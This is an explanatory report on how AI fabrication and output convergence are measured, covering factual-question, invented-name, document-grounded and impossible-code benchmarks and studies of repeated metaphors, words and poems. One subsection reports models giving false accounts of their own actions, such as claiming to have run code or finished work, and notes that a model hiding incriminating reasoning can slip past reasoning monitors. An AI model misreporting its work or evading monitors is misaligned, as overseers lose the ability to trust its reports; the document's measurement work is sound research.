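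For fabrication, the most informative comparison is between a base model and its post-trained version on the same questions. The error limit applies only to the base model, so a developer who trains a model to abstain could bring its fabrication rate well below the singleton rate. If the post-trained model still fabricates as often as the base model, being able to say that it doesn't know has not reduced its fabrications.

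## Tests of how often models fabricate

To count fabrications, researchers need questions that let them tell when a specific detail in an answer has no support. Some tests ask short factual questions with known answers. Others ask about things that do not exist, ask for facts missing from a supplied document, or request code that nobody could write as asked. Reported fabrication rates range from under 1% to over 90% and depend on the test as much as on the model.

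### Short factual questions

Fabrication tests usually sort responses into right, wrong and abstained. OpenAI published the share of responses in each category for two of its models on SimpleQA. The remaining rows of this table are calculated from those shares.

| Measure | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions it tried to answer | 76% | 54% |
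| Wrong, as a share of questions it did not get right | 99% | 33% |
| Right minus wrong | −51 | −4 |

o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, despite a far higher error rate. But gpt-5-thinking-mini was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered. Its "hallucination rate" could be 26%, 33% or 54%, depending on the definition.

These tests count ordinary mistakes too, so the share of wrong answers is an upper limit on fabrication for the questions asked.

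The newest independent figures come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026. Its questions cover law, health, business, software engineering and other fields. The company defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct, including abstentions. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%.

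A model can achieve a low rate on this measure without knowing much. In an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that almost never gave a wrong answer when it did not know the right one. Gemini 4 Argon is much stronger, but it was not among the top three for net score, roughly the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Third place scored 46, so Argon answered at most about half the questions correctly.

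Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, with 68% of questions right and a net score of 46. This implies that it got about 22% wrong, which would be a hallucination rate of about 69%. Fable might be the better choice for a user who can check its answers, and Argon for one who can't.

When the test first appeared in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, 28%, and Artificial Analysis (2025) reported rates more than three times as high for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best rates have clearly fallen since then, although the comparison is rough because the questions have changed. Memorised test questions do not seem to explain the scores, since net scores on the published and secret questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models.

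Developers also publish their own measurements in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model answered 12.1% of multilingual factual questions incorrectly and said it was unsure on 55.2%, so it answered at most about a third correctly. Like gpt-5-thinking-mini, it kept its error rate low largely by abstaining.

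### Things that do not exist

If a question is about something that doesn't exist, any specific answer is an invention, so the tester doesn't need to look up the truth. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) generated more than 60,000 names for nonexistent things by recombining real names. For example, they joined parts of "enteric" and "macromolecule" to make "entermolecule", then replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to get "entermolecule chemistry". For events, organisations and works, they combined common patterns with more specific words, as in "Battle for Wagner". They then searched more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text and discarded every name that appeared there.

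Six small models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters each, answered questions about the whole set. On average, they treated an invented name as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, and gave a meaning for it 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. Overall rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Llama's low rate is less impressive because the models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on real, common ones.

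Larger models had the same weakness when a question assumed that an invented term was real. With its reasoning set to low, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b accepted only 4% of the terms when asked directly, but gave a place of origin for 73% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 3% and gave a meaning for 35%. Size alone did not help, as Llama 3 70B supplied meanings for 51% of the terms, compared with 26% for the 8B version. Specialised training had mixed results. A medical version of Gemma fabricated about half as often as the general version on medical terms, but a legal version of Mistral fabricated on 90% of legal terms, compared with 64% for the general version.

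The rates for meanings may be somewhat too high. One generated term, "levamisole dermatitis", combines the name of a drug with the word for skin inflammation, so a doctor who had never seen the phrase might explain it much as a model would. On the other hand, the test misses false claims in answers that decline to describe the invented thing. Jung and Gonen checked 64 such answers and found false claims about related things in 11.

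Jung and Gonen also asked about rare real concepts, which appeared no more than 15 times in the text collection. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with those for rare concepts and 0.322 with those for common ones, so a model that readily answers questions about invented concepts will probably do the same for rare ones. This fits the mathematical argument that models have most trouble with facts their training text seldom mentions. The evidence is indirect, because Jung and Gonen compared how often models abstained, not how many of their answers about rare concepts were false.

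Their strongest models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, date from 2025. Anthropic tested a more recent model of its own, Claude Mythos Preview, on questions with false premises. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that it rejected the premise 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

### Facts missing from a document

Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, used a benchmark called RIKER to test how often models add details that aren't in their source documents. A program fills a database with fictional people, properties and prices, then writes leases, sales reports and staff evaluations from it. Since the database holds every fact, software can score the answers without a human or AI judge.

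About a tenth of the questions are about people who aren't in any of the documents, or about details missing from a particular lease, such as a pet deposit. The only correct reply to these is that the answer is unknown or not applicable. Roig tested 33 models with about 32,000 tokens of documents, 24 of them with 128,000 and 11 with 200,000. Roig later ran a larger test of fabrication on ten models. The table gives the fabrication rates for some of them.

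| Model | 32,000 tokens, main test | 32,000 tokens, larger test | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 7.9% | Not tested |
| GLM-4.6 | 10.2% | 9.7% | 22.9% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 6.8% | 18.4% | 15.8% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.1% | 15.5% | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 40.9% | 19.9% | 9.6% | 15.2% |

The rise in GLM-4.6's fabrication rate from 10.2% to 78.6% is the most dramatic result, but it appears to reflect a general breakdown. Between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, the model's accuracy on facts found in a single document also fell, from 91.4% to 47.3%, and some of its answers to other questions ran on until the testing software cut them off. The scoring also counts any reply other than the expected one as a fabrication, so a garbled answer would count.

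Roig concluded that most models fabricate more with longer documents. The main test gives this little support, since seven of the 11 models tested at all three lengths had lower rates at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000. However, the rates for the shortest documents rest on only about 11 questions, each asked eight times. The larger test used four sets of 150 such questions and gave quite different results for some models. (Roig gives its document length as 32,000 tokens in one place and 128,000 in another, but the total token count works out at about 27,500 per question, which fits the shorter length.)

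Of the five models with results, four fabricated more at 200,000 tokens than at that sounder baseline. Apart from GLM-4.6's, the increases were between 6 and 9 percentage points, and two of the four models were versions of the same one. Longer documents therefore probably increase fabrication, though usually by a modest amount.

The larger test also shows that finding a fact in documents and not fabricating an answer when the fact is missing are separate abilities. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 95.1% of questions correctly when the documents contained the fact, close to GLM-4.5's 96.7%. When the fact was missing, DeepSeek-V3.1 fabricated an answer 17.3% of the time, about eight times as often as GLM-4.5.

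Some newer tests check whole pieces of work in this way. In the legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, which Artificial Analysis built with the legal AI company Harvey, a panel of three judges compares each piece of work with its source documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

### Code that nobody can write as asked

A programmer may ask for something impossible, such as a program that uses a package nobody has published. (A package is ready-made code that programmers download.) In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 270 such requests to 17 models with publicly downloadable parameters. They also gave them 91 similar tasks that had solutions, to catch any model that refused everything.

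Of the responses to the impossible requests, 54% contained what Dasu and colleagues call hallucinated code and 31% were refusals. The remaining 15% were other sensible responses, such as ones that corrected a misspelled name. Only one of the 1,547 responses to solvable tasks was a refusal. The next table gives the hallucination rates by model size, in billions of parameters.

| Request | Up to 7 billion | 14 to 32 billion | 80 billion or more |
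|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts logic, mathematics or another known limit | 84% | 49% | 32% |
| Names a plausible thing that does not exist | 88% | 71% | 61% |
| Has a typo, a wrong language or an altered classic problem, or is open-ended | 34% | 10% | 13% |

Larger models were much better than smaller ones at recognising impossible tasks, but their advantage was smaller for nonexistent packages and features. Dasu and colleagues compressed all the models up to 32 billion parameters and ran the larger ones at full precision, which may explain part of the larger models' advantage. gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which share a training recipe, both had an overall rate of 46%.

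The 54% combines different kinds of failure. A program that claims to do something mathematically impossible is wrong, but the model that wrote it may not have invented any specific detail. Failures on requests that name nonexistent things are closer to fabrication as defined here, and the average failure rate on those requests was about 72% across all 17 models.

One request asked for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", a JavaScript package that does not exist. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, replied with an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models failed on this request. Such answers are a security risk because an attacker can publish harmful code under the invented name for people to install. Because the user supplied the name in this study, the results show how often models fail to notice a false name, not how often they invent one.

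In the study by Dasu and colleagues, an AI judge classed 66% of the hallucinations as confident fabrications, meaning complete code with no warning. In another 19%, the model warned that something might not exist or work but wrote the code anyway, and in 13% it solved a different problem without saying so. These shares are approximate, because the judge and a human agreed on the type for only 67% of a sample of 42 hallucinations.

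Running the code would expose only some of the hallucinations. About 47% would cause errors during installation, import or compilation because they relied on something nonexistent. Another 43% were false claims in the comments or explanation about what the code did, and the code itself could run normally.

Invented details can also make a false answer more convincing. gpt-oss-120b gave installation commands for a compiler setting that does not exist, along with a table of common problems and their fixes. This is consistent with earlier research on ordinary prose, in which Sui and colleagues reported in 2024 that fabricated answers read more like stories than accurate ones did. They studied older models and measured average differences, so readers can't use the finding to tell whether a particular answer is false.

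### Invented accounts of a model's own actions

Many models can now run code, open files or search the web, and their descriptions of what they did can also be fabricated. In 2025 the research laboratory Transluce reported that answers from OpenAI's o3 model included false claims that it had run code.

Tests that grade only the final answer will miss false claims about how the model reached it. For example, a model may add up a column of figures correctly but falsely claim to have checked the total with a program. The user may trust the next total more because of that claim. Testers can catch such claims by comparing them with a log of the commands the system executed. Many chatbot users never see this log.

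OpenAI has since measured this behaviour in its own models. The analyst firm Futurum Group writes in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* that, according to OpenAI's system card, GPT-6 Astra fabricated completed work much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The firm gives no percentages, so the comparison does not show how common the behaviour still is.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, but that category includes much more than fabricated work. The card also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. A monitor that relies on this reasoning might therefore miss some false reports of finished work, which makes logs of the model's actions more important.

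### From test rates to ordinary use

Test designers choose hard questions because easy ones don't separate good models from bad. When Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, most models' net scores fell even though the models had not changed. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its benchmarks of challenging requests focus on cases its earlier models handled badly, and that error rates on these benchmarks do not represent average use. Those benchmarks concern harmful requests, but the same caution applies to tests of fabrication.

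Tests on more typical questions give much lower rates than the 26% and 75% in the SimpleQA comparison. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 Thinking on prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations and found that 0.8% of claims were incorrect and 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error. The second figure is higher partly because a response usually makes several claims. These are OpenAI's own figures, reported secondhand, for a model it has since replaced.

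When the grader is a model, low fabrication rates are harder to measure accurately than high ones. Suppose a grader catches 95% of fabrications but also wrongly flags 2% of sound answers. If the true rate is 50%, the measured rate is 48.5%, which is close enough. If the true rate is 1%, the measured rate is 2.9%, and about two thirds of the flagged answers are sound. Dasu and colleagues found that their grader agreed with human labels on whether a response was a hallucination, a refusal or a correct answer in 94% of 138 cases. That level of agreement is adequate for measuring rates near 54% but would not be for rates near 1%.

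Jung and Gonen compared their AI judge with four people on 120 responses, and it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. But the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also one of the models they tested. Roig avoided AI judges by using fictional documents, though these lack the scanning errors and contradictions of real business records.

Hallucination rates also vary with small changes in wording. In the code study, the rate was 64% for requests phrased as work on internal documentation and 43% for requests phrased as coming from someone learning the language. Each task appeared in only one phrasing, so some of this gap may come from differences between the tasks. Differences between requests explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between models explained 15%. Access to tools also affects the results. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots with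 web search often abstained when asked about invented names, probably because the search found nothing.

Estimating how often models fabricate in ordinary use would require a random sample of real conversations and a check of every claim in them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 test comes closest, but its prompts only resembled real conversations, and a model with web access graded the responses.

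## Tests of how similar model outputs are

A tester can check a factual answer against a record, but metaphors about time have no correct amount of variety. A test of convergence therefore needs a rule for when two answers count as the same and a baseline for how similar answers would be without convergence. The best-known study used a weak baseline. Later tests avoid part of the difficulty by counting words, and a few compare models with people.

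### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang and colleagues built Infinity-Chat, a collection of 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They gave a sample of the requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They measured the embedding similarity between answers and treated values above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

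To compare models with each other, researchers pooled 1,250 answers to each request, 50 from each of 25 models, and picked out the 50 most similar. These came from about 8 different models on average. If every model had its own way of answering, all 50 would come from a single model. Schaeffer and colleagues add that if it made no difference which model wrote an answer, 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 models. The result of 8 is closer to 1 than to 22, but nobody has measured the figure for 25 varied human writers.

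The paper's main illustration plots metaphors about time from 25 models as dots on a plane. Jiang and colleagues saw two clusters, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

Researchers also gathered 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers. Scores from reward models, which guide preference training, correlated less with people's average ratings among answers of similar quality than they did overall. This drop is weak evidence of a fault in reward models, because correlations tend to fall in any group selected for similar ratings, where the ratings vary less. Such a mismatch could still add to convergence, because training magnifies small differences in reward.

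### A stricter baseline

In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined these results, partly using answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the original models. They objected mainly to the baseline. The original study compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, such as an introduction to an invented religion and an account of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Pairs of unrelated answers score only about 0.11, and almost any two answers on the same topic will score higher.

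Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a harder comparison, with pairs of answers that respond to the same request but express different ideas, such as a river and a thief as metaphors for time. They identified these pairs in two ways. For 50 requests, they grouped answers by their embeddings and compared answers from different groups. For 15 requests, an AI model read 100 answers each and labelled the main idea of every one. Both methods gave medians just above 0.7, so many pairs of different ideas pass the original thresholds:

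| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, as reported by Jiang and colleagues | 81% | 61.2% |
| Different ideas, identified from embeddings | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, identified by an AI reader | 54% | 20% |

The figures in the first row come from answers sampled with min-p, a decoding method meant to increase variety. The original default settings gave figures at least as high.

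Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs of different ideas. This gap is what remains of the original effect under the stricter baseline, and it means that many answers did repeat an idea. It doesn't mean that models repeat ideas more than people do. The stricter baseline contains no repeated ideas, so a group of human writers would probably exceed it too.

Similarity scores are also a rough guide to whether two answers share an idea. If we pick one pair that the AI reader labelled as having the same idea and one pair it labelled as having different ideas, the first pair has the higher similarity about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. NoveltyBench, a benchmark that Yiming Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, uses a classifier instead of a similarity score, trained on human-written responses to recognise when two answers are distinct. Schaeffer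 and colleagues report that the corresponding figure for this classifier was 81%, using human judgments of which answers were equivalent. That seems better, although the answers and labels were different.

Another problem with a fixed threshold is that a similarity of 0.8 may be unusually high for one request and ordinary for another. When Schaeffer and colleagues grouped answers by embeddings, the typical similarity between different ideas ranged from 0.26 to 0.90, depending on the request.

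### Metaphors about time

The two clusters in the original plot partly reflect the way it was drawn. A two-dimensional plot of embeddings shows only the two directions in which the answers differ most. For the shared data, those directions captured only 18% to 19% of the variation, so the plot left out most of the differences between answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked for clusters in the full embeddings of 750 new time metaphors from 15 models. Three clustering methods found 31, 11 and 14 clusters in the new set, and 42, 5 and 4 in the shared data. However, when the researchers cut the shared data to the size of the new set, two of the methods found between one and three clusters. The cluster counts alone don't settle whether the original description was right.

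Counting what each answer compares time to is more informative. An AI reader, Claude Fable 5, recorded every comparison in both sets of answers. As a check, a separate run of the model labelled 100 answers from each set without seeing the earlier labels. The two runs agreed on whether a river appeared for all 100 of the new answers and 98 of the original ones.

| Time compared to | All 750 new answers | The 617 new answers with one metaphor | 2,150 original answers |
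|---|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 85.1% | 90.2% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| A sculptor | 18.4% | 3.6% | 1.3% |

(The first column adds up to more than 100% because 132 answers offered a list of metaphors.)

Weavers were a small minority in both sets, so the original answers contained one dominant comparison and many rare ones. In the 617 answers with one metaphor, the shares are 0.851 for rivers, 0.052 for thieves, 0.039 for weavers, 0.036 for sculptors and 0.023 for everything else. Multiplying each share by minus its natural logarithm gives 0.137, 0.153, 0.126, 0.119 and 0.086, which add up to an entropy of about 0.62. The effective number of comparisons is the exponential of this entropy, 1.86. Although the answers contain 11 different comparisons, they are less varied than a set split evenly between two.

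An effective number has to be read together with the largest share. Two comparisons with shares of 69% and 31% would also give an effective number of about 1.86, and the answers would then form two real clusters. Here one comparison accounts for 85% of the 617 answers, so two answers drawn at random match about 73% of the time.

Including the lists raises the effective number for the new answers to 6.23. Of the 37 comparisons found, 26 appeared only in lists, which came from 5 of the 15 models. The effect is stronger in the original answers, where removing one model that wrote long lists of ideas lowers the effective number from 7.11 to 2.05.

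Schaeffer and colleagues emphasise the rare alternatives because a change of prompt might bring them out. The concentration matters more to someone who asks for one metaphor and gets one. The reanalysis shows that the original description of two clusters was wrong, but the answers are even more alike than that description suggested. Jiang and colleagues posted a revised version of their paper on 6 October 2026.

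Metaphors about time were unusually similar, though. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors about 11 other topics and had the AI reader label the main idea in samples of 100 answers. The most common idea accounted for about 72% of answers about change and 68% of those about time, but only 24% of those about food and 23% of those about nature. The effective number of ideas ranged from 1.6 for change to 4.9 for nature.

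In the same data, answers from the same model were more alike than answers from different models, although Jiang and colleagues considered convergence between models more pronounced. Across the 12 topics, two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, while the published figures imply only about 0.65 for answers from different models. For the topic of time, the averages were 0.85 and about 0.69. Models that nearly all write about rivers can still differ in length, wording and layout, which affect embedding similarity, so a writer who switches models will probably get a different sentence about a river.

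### One-word answers

Asking for a single word removes differences in phrasing and layout between answers. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) sent 96 requests, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", to 105 models from more than 20 developers, eight times each. Two answers count as the same only if the words match, apart from plurals and spelling variants. Unless stated otherwise, the figures here come from the expanded version of October 2026. The first version, from July 2026, covered 44 models and 31 requests.

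In 28 of the 96 categories, one word made up at least 80% of all answers. The models answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked for a tree, "hammer" 95% of the time for a tool and "rose" 92% of the time for a flower. In the median category, the most common word made up 58% of answers. When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time, although they gave 122 different words in total.

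Parikh found slightly more concentration among the 87 models from major American, Chinese and business-focused developers than in the whole group, so it does not come mainly from small or unusual models. The concentration also persisted without the one-word limit, with oak still coming first in 95% of replies about trees. The limit did change the answers when models were asked for names of people. Asked for a painter, they most often gave Picasso with the limit but usually started with Vincent van Gogh without it.

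Word frequency does not explain the results either. The models' most common answer was also the most frequent word in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories. For example, potato is a more common word than carrot, but it made up only 4 of 828 answers for a vegetable, while carrot made up 92%. If the observed answers had occurred in proportion to their frequency in ordinary text, the most common answer would have had an average share of 12%, but it averaged 63%.

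Even models that avoid the most common answer tend to agree with each other. When models were asked to name a condiment, 91% of the answers other than ketchup were mustard. When they were asked to name an inventor, 95% of the answers other than Edison were Tesla. Asking for something unusual changed which answers the models agreed on. In an earlier version, which tested 44 models, 44% of answers to a request for an unusual fruit were durian and 34% were rambutan.

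Parikh scores each model by how surprising its answers are, given the answers of all the other models:

surprisal = −log₂((n + 1)/(N + V))

where n is the number of times other models gave the same answer, N is the total number of their answers in that category, and V is the number of different answers. Adding 1 and V prevents an infinite score for an answer nobody else gave. Ignoring that correction, an answer that makes up half of the others' answers scores 1 bit, and one that makes up an eighth scores 3 bits. A model's overall score is the average across its answers.

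Scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4. A high score is not always desirable. Of Phi-4's answers, 32% were unique to it, but only 15 of a sample of 22 unique answers fitted the category. Phi-4 gave "barometer" as a type of weather, for example.

High scores can also come from either uncommon answers or varied ones. Claude Fable 5 consistently chose less common words, naming gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit all eight times. Other models scored highly mainly because their answers varied between attempts. WizardLM-2's score, for instance, fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94 when Parikh set the temperature to zero.

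This test is useful because nobody has to judge whether two answers express the same idea, so the convergence cannot be an artefact of embeddings. However, a preference for oaks matters little in itself, and the test covers only one kind of request, so it does not measure how much convergence there is in longer writing.

### More than a million poems

In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) counted repeated words in longer texts. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 topics and had 19 models write requests for each combination, so that the results would not depend on one wording. Sixteen open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, then wrote a poem for every request, producing more than 1.1 million poems in English.

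OLMo 3.1 and Llama 3.2, which come from different developers, began haiku about incarceration with nearly the same line: "Cold stone walls confine" and "Cold steel walls confine".

Matthews and Hamilton measured the similarity of two poems by dividing the number of distinct content words they share by the number of distinct content words in the two poems together. For poems by the same model with the same form and topic, the average was 0.159 for haiku and 0.082 for couplets. If two poems have the same number of distinct content words, a score of 0.159 means that about 27% of each poem's content words also appear in the other, and a score of 0.082 means that about 15% do.

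Poems by any single model overlapped more than poems of the same form and topic by randomly chosen models. The comparison used the same form and topic because poems on the same topic would share some words anyway. Similarity scores for metaphors showed the same pattern, with answers from one model closer to each other than answers from different models.

Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other words and phrases were typical of particular model families. "Plea" appeared in 26% to 53% of poems by Gemma models, depending on size, but in at most 2% of poems by any other model. Ministral models opened 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". Some models added titles without being asked. Seven of the ten most repeated titles began with "The Weight of", and 1,219 poems were called "The Weight of Light".

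The models used many different rhyming words, but they used most of their rhymes rarely. Even Qwen3 4B, which used the fewest rhyming words, had 3,794 different words that rhymed with another word within two lines. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up between 31% and 50% of all the rhymes counted, depending on the model. Larger models used more different rhymes, but small models rhymed a similar share of their vocabulary.

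Matthews and Hamilton conclude that models can write varied poems but usually don't. Their counts fit that conclusion, although rare words are almost certain to appear in a large collection, and a reader who asks for one poem will rarely see them. Poems that share vocabulary may also differ in content, since two poems containing "light" may be about quite different things.

### Comparisons with people

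Without human answers for comparison, it is hard to tell whether any of this repetition is excessive. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so models that do the same may reflect how people write. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers to three prompts from people online, but did not use them as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

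*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares people and models on the same prompts. The average similarity was 0.857 among repeated answers from one model and 0.657 among human answers. This comparison makes people look more varied, because the human answers came from about three different people and the model answers came from a single model. It is fairer to compare different models with different people, and most pairs of models still gave more similar answers than people did.

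The pattern held in every language tested except Basque, where the human answers were closer together. These figures are not directly comparable with the value of about 0.65 for metaphors by different models, because typical similarity depends heavily on the prompt.

Parikh compared models' one-word answers with the first word each American undergraduate gave for a category in lists collected in about 2004. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of 20 shared categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'.

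| Answer | Share of models' answers | Share of students' first answers |
|---|---|---|
| Oak, for a tree | 95% | 31% |
| Orange, for a fruit | 0.4% | 14% |
| Tomato, for a vegetable | 0.2% | 11% |
| Doctor, for an occupation | 32% | 33% |
| United States, for a country | 0.2% | 66% |

Students most often named their own country, which a model does not have, so the last row provides little evidence about convergence. The procedures also differed, since students listed as many words as they could while models gave only one.

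The comparison used one first answer from each student but eight from each model, which could have made the models' answers look more concentrated. Parikh therefore repeated it with one vote per model, its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with full human data. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for students. The difference in procedure is unlikely to explain all of so large a gap, and students from one country are probably less varied than people in general. Of the models' votes, 92% went to words that at least one student had also given.

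The comparison for poems is less convincing. In 1,442 human poems from the Poetry Foundation's collection, the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 12% of all rhymes, well below the 31% to 50% that Matthews and Hamilton found for models. But each model wrote about 49 times as many poems as were in the human collection. A larger collection includes more words and rhymes that appear only once or twice, so the most common 1% covers more items and usually a larger share of the total. Published poets are also a demanding standard, and their poems differed from the models' in their mix of forms and topics.

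Parikh also cites a comparison by Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' answers on creativity tests were far more alike than people's. Human answers were more varied in most of these comparisons, and the one-word test gives the clearest estimate of the difference. The evidence is weaker for stories, advice and other long answers, where the human data are sparse or poorly matched.

### Are newer models more alike?

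Most of the models that wrote the new time metaphors were newer than those in the original study, but the similarity within each model was about the same. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore found no sign that later training had removed the repetition. Their comparison covers only two points in time and uses different sets of prompts.

Parikh followed six model families across releases. A lower surprisal score means a model's answers are closer to those of the other models.

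| Family | Earlier model | Later model | Later still |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5: 2.06 | GPT-6.1 Sol: 1.24 | |
| Gemini | 2.5 Pro: 2.11 | 3.6 Flash: 1.13 | |
| Grok | 4.20: 1.82 | 4.5: 1.17 | |
| Qwen | 2.5 72B: 1.98 | Qwen 3 models: 1.20 to 1.57 | |
| Claude | 3 Haiku: 2.29 | Opus 4.5: 1.00 | Sonnet 5.5: 1.98 |
| DeepSeek | v3-0324: 1.61 | v3.2: 3.23 | v4-pro: 1.81 |

Across the six families, later releases scored slightly lower, with a rank correlation of −0.27. But some comparisons mix small and large models. When Parikh compared small models only with small ones and large with large, the correlation weakened to −0.12, which could easily be chance. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen have moved towards the common answers, but there is no general trend.

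The ranking of models hardly changed when Parikh weighted three periods equally. This was a check on whether older models score higher only because the comparison group contains so many new ones.

A model's size may matter separately from its age. According to Parikh's summary of NoveltyBench, larger models often gave less varied answers than smaller ones in the same family. The settings a company chooses also matter. For 25 models whose reasoning Parikh could turn off, the average score was 1.54 with the usual settings and 2.10 without reasoning, so reasoning made the answers more conventional.

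DeepSeek built v3.2 on the same base model as v3-0324, with further training and a new method of reinforcement learning. v3-0324 gave the same word all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while v3.2 did so in 7. At temperature zero, their scores were much closer, at 1.48 and 2.03. The further training therefore widened the range of answers the model gives when sampling more than it changed the model's first choice.

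## Tests of whether models fabricate the same things

Different models often give the same answer to questions that have many acceptable answers. Made-up names and dates are even less constrained, so one might expect fabrications to differ. People who check a chatbot's answer by asking again, or by asking another chatbot, need to know whether they do.

### Questions about invented concepts

In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested whether one model could guess what another had made up. The first model invents a concept, writes a four-choice question about it as if it were real, and marks one option as correct. The second model gets the question in a new session, with the options shuffled. Because the concept is invented, no option is factually correct, and random guesses should match the answer the first model marked 25% of the time.

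Thirteen models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families wrote 8,840 questions about invented concepts in 17 college subjects. They wrote half of the questions directly. For the other half, the model first wrote a textbook paragraph explaining the concept and then based a question on it. The model answering the question did not see the paragraph.

On average, answers matched the key 54% of the time for direct questions and 86% for questions based on a paragraph. Some pairs of models reached 96%. If models guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise the intended option, they recognised it for about 39% of direct questions and 81% of paragraph-based ones.

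On direct questions, models did best with those generated by models in their own family. This advantage faded on the paragraph-based questions, where GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B did slightly better than the others with almost every model's questions.

The percentages leave out refusals. Claude 3 Opus answered 44% of the direct questions, sometimes responding that the concept was fictional, but it answered 87% of the paragraph-based ones. Most other models refused almost no paragraph-based questions. When a question was based on a worked-out explanation, its answer was therefore easier to guess and the invented concept was harder to recognise as false.

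### Do the questions give the answers away?

A high match rate doesn't prove that two models would invent the same thing. The answering model only had to choose among four options that another model had written, and the wording may point to the intended one. One question asked which factor does not help a story resonate, according to an invented theory of "narrative resonance". The options were universal human experiences, archetypical themes, symbolic motifs, and adherence to established literary conventions. A reader who has never heard of the theory can see that the last is the odd one out.

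Zhou and colleagues tried several explanations of this kind:

- **Human guessing.** Three AI researchers answered 340 of the questions. They did much worse than the models, especially on the paragraph-based questions, though three people are a small sample.
- **Length.** In the paragraph-based questions of most models, the correct option was the longest more than half the time. Always choosing the longest would beat chance but fall well short of 86%.
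- **Plausible wording.** Four models calculated how probable each option was as a direct reply to the question. The most probable option was correct for about a third of direct questions and about half of paragraph-based ones.
- **Order.** Leaving the options in their original order raised the match rate, by up to 10 points when a model answered its own direct questions. Models evidently have habits about where they put the correct option, but the main results used shuffled options.

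No single clue explains the results, but several together might, because a model can weigh length, wording and the contrast between options at once. The experiment is good evidence that models agree on what a plausible made-up answer looks like, but weaker evidence that they would make up the same answer without being shown it.

Questions about invented short stories gave similar results. One question was what message was hidden in a locket that Sarah found in the basement. The key was "a secret code", and the other options were map coordinates, an old photograph and an apology note. On average, answers matched the key 54% of the time when the model wrote such a question directly and 58% when it wrote the story first. Writing the source text first helped much less here than with definitions, perhaps because a definition limits which option sounds right, while a plot detail is more arbitrary.

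The effect does not depend on post-training the answering model. Base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B matched the answer key about as often as their post-trained versions, whereas most older models, including the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, scored close to chance. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the text used to train the newer base models caused this difference. Alternatively, the older models may have been bad at multiple-choice questions. Post-trained models wrote all the questions, so the experiment does not show that base models fabricate the same things.

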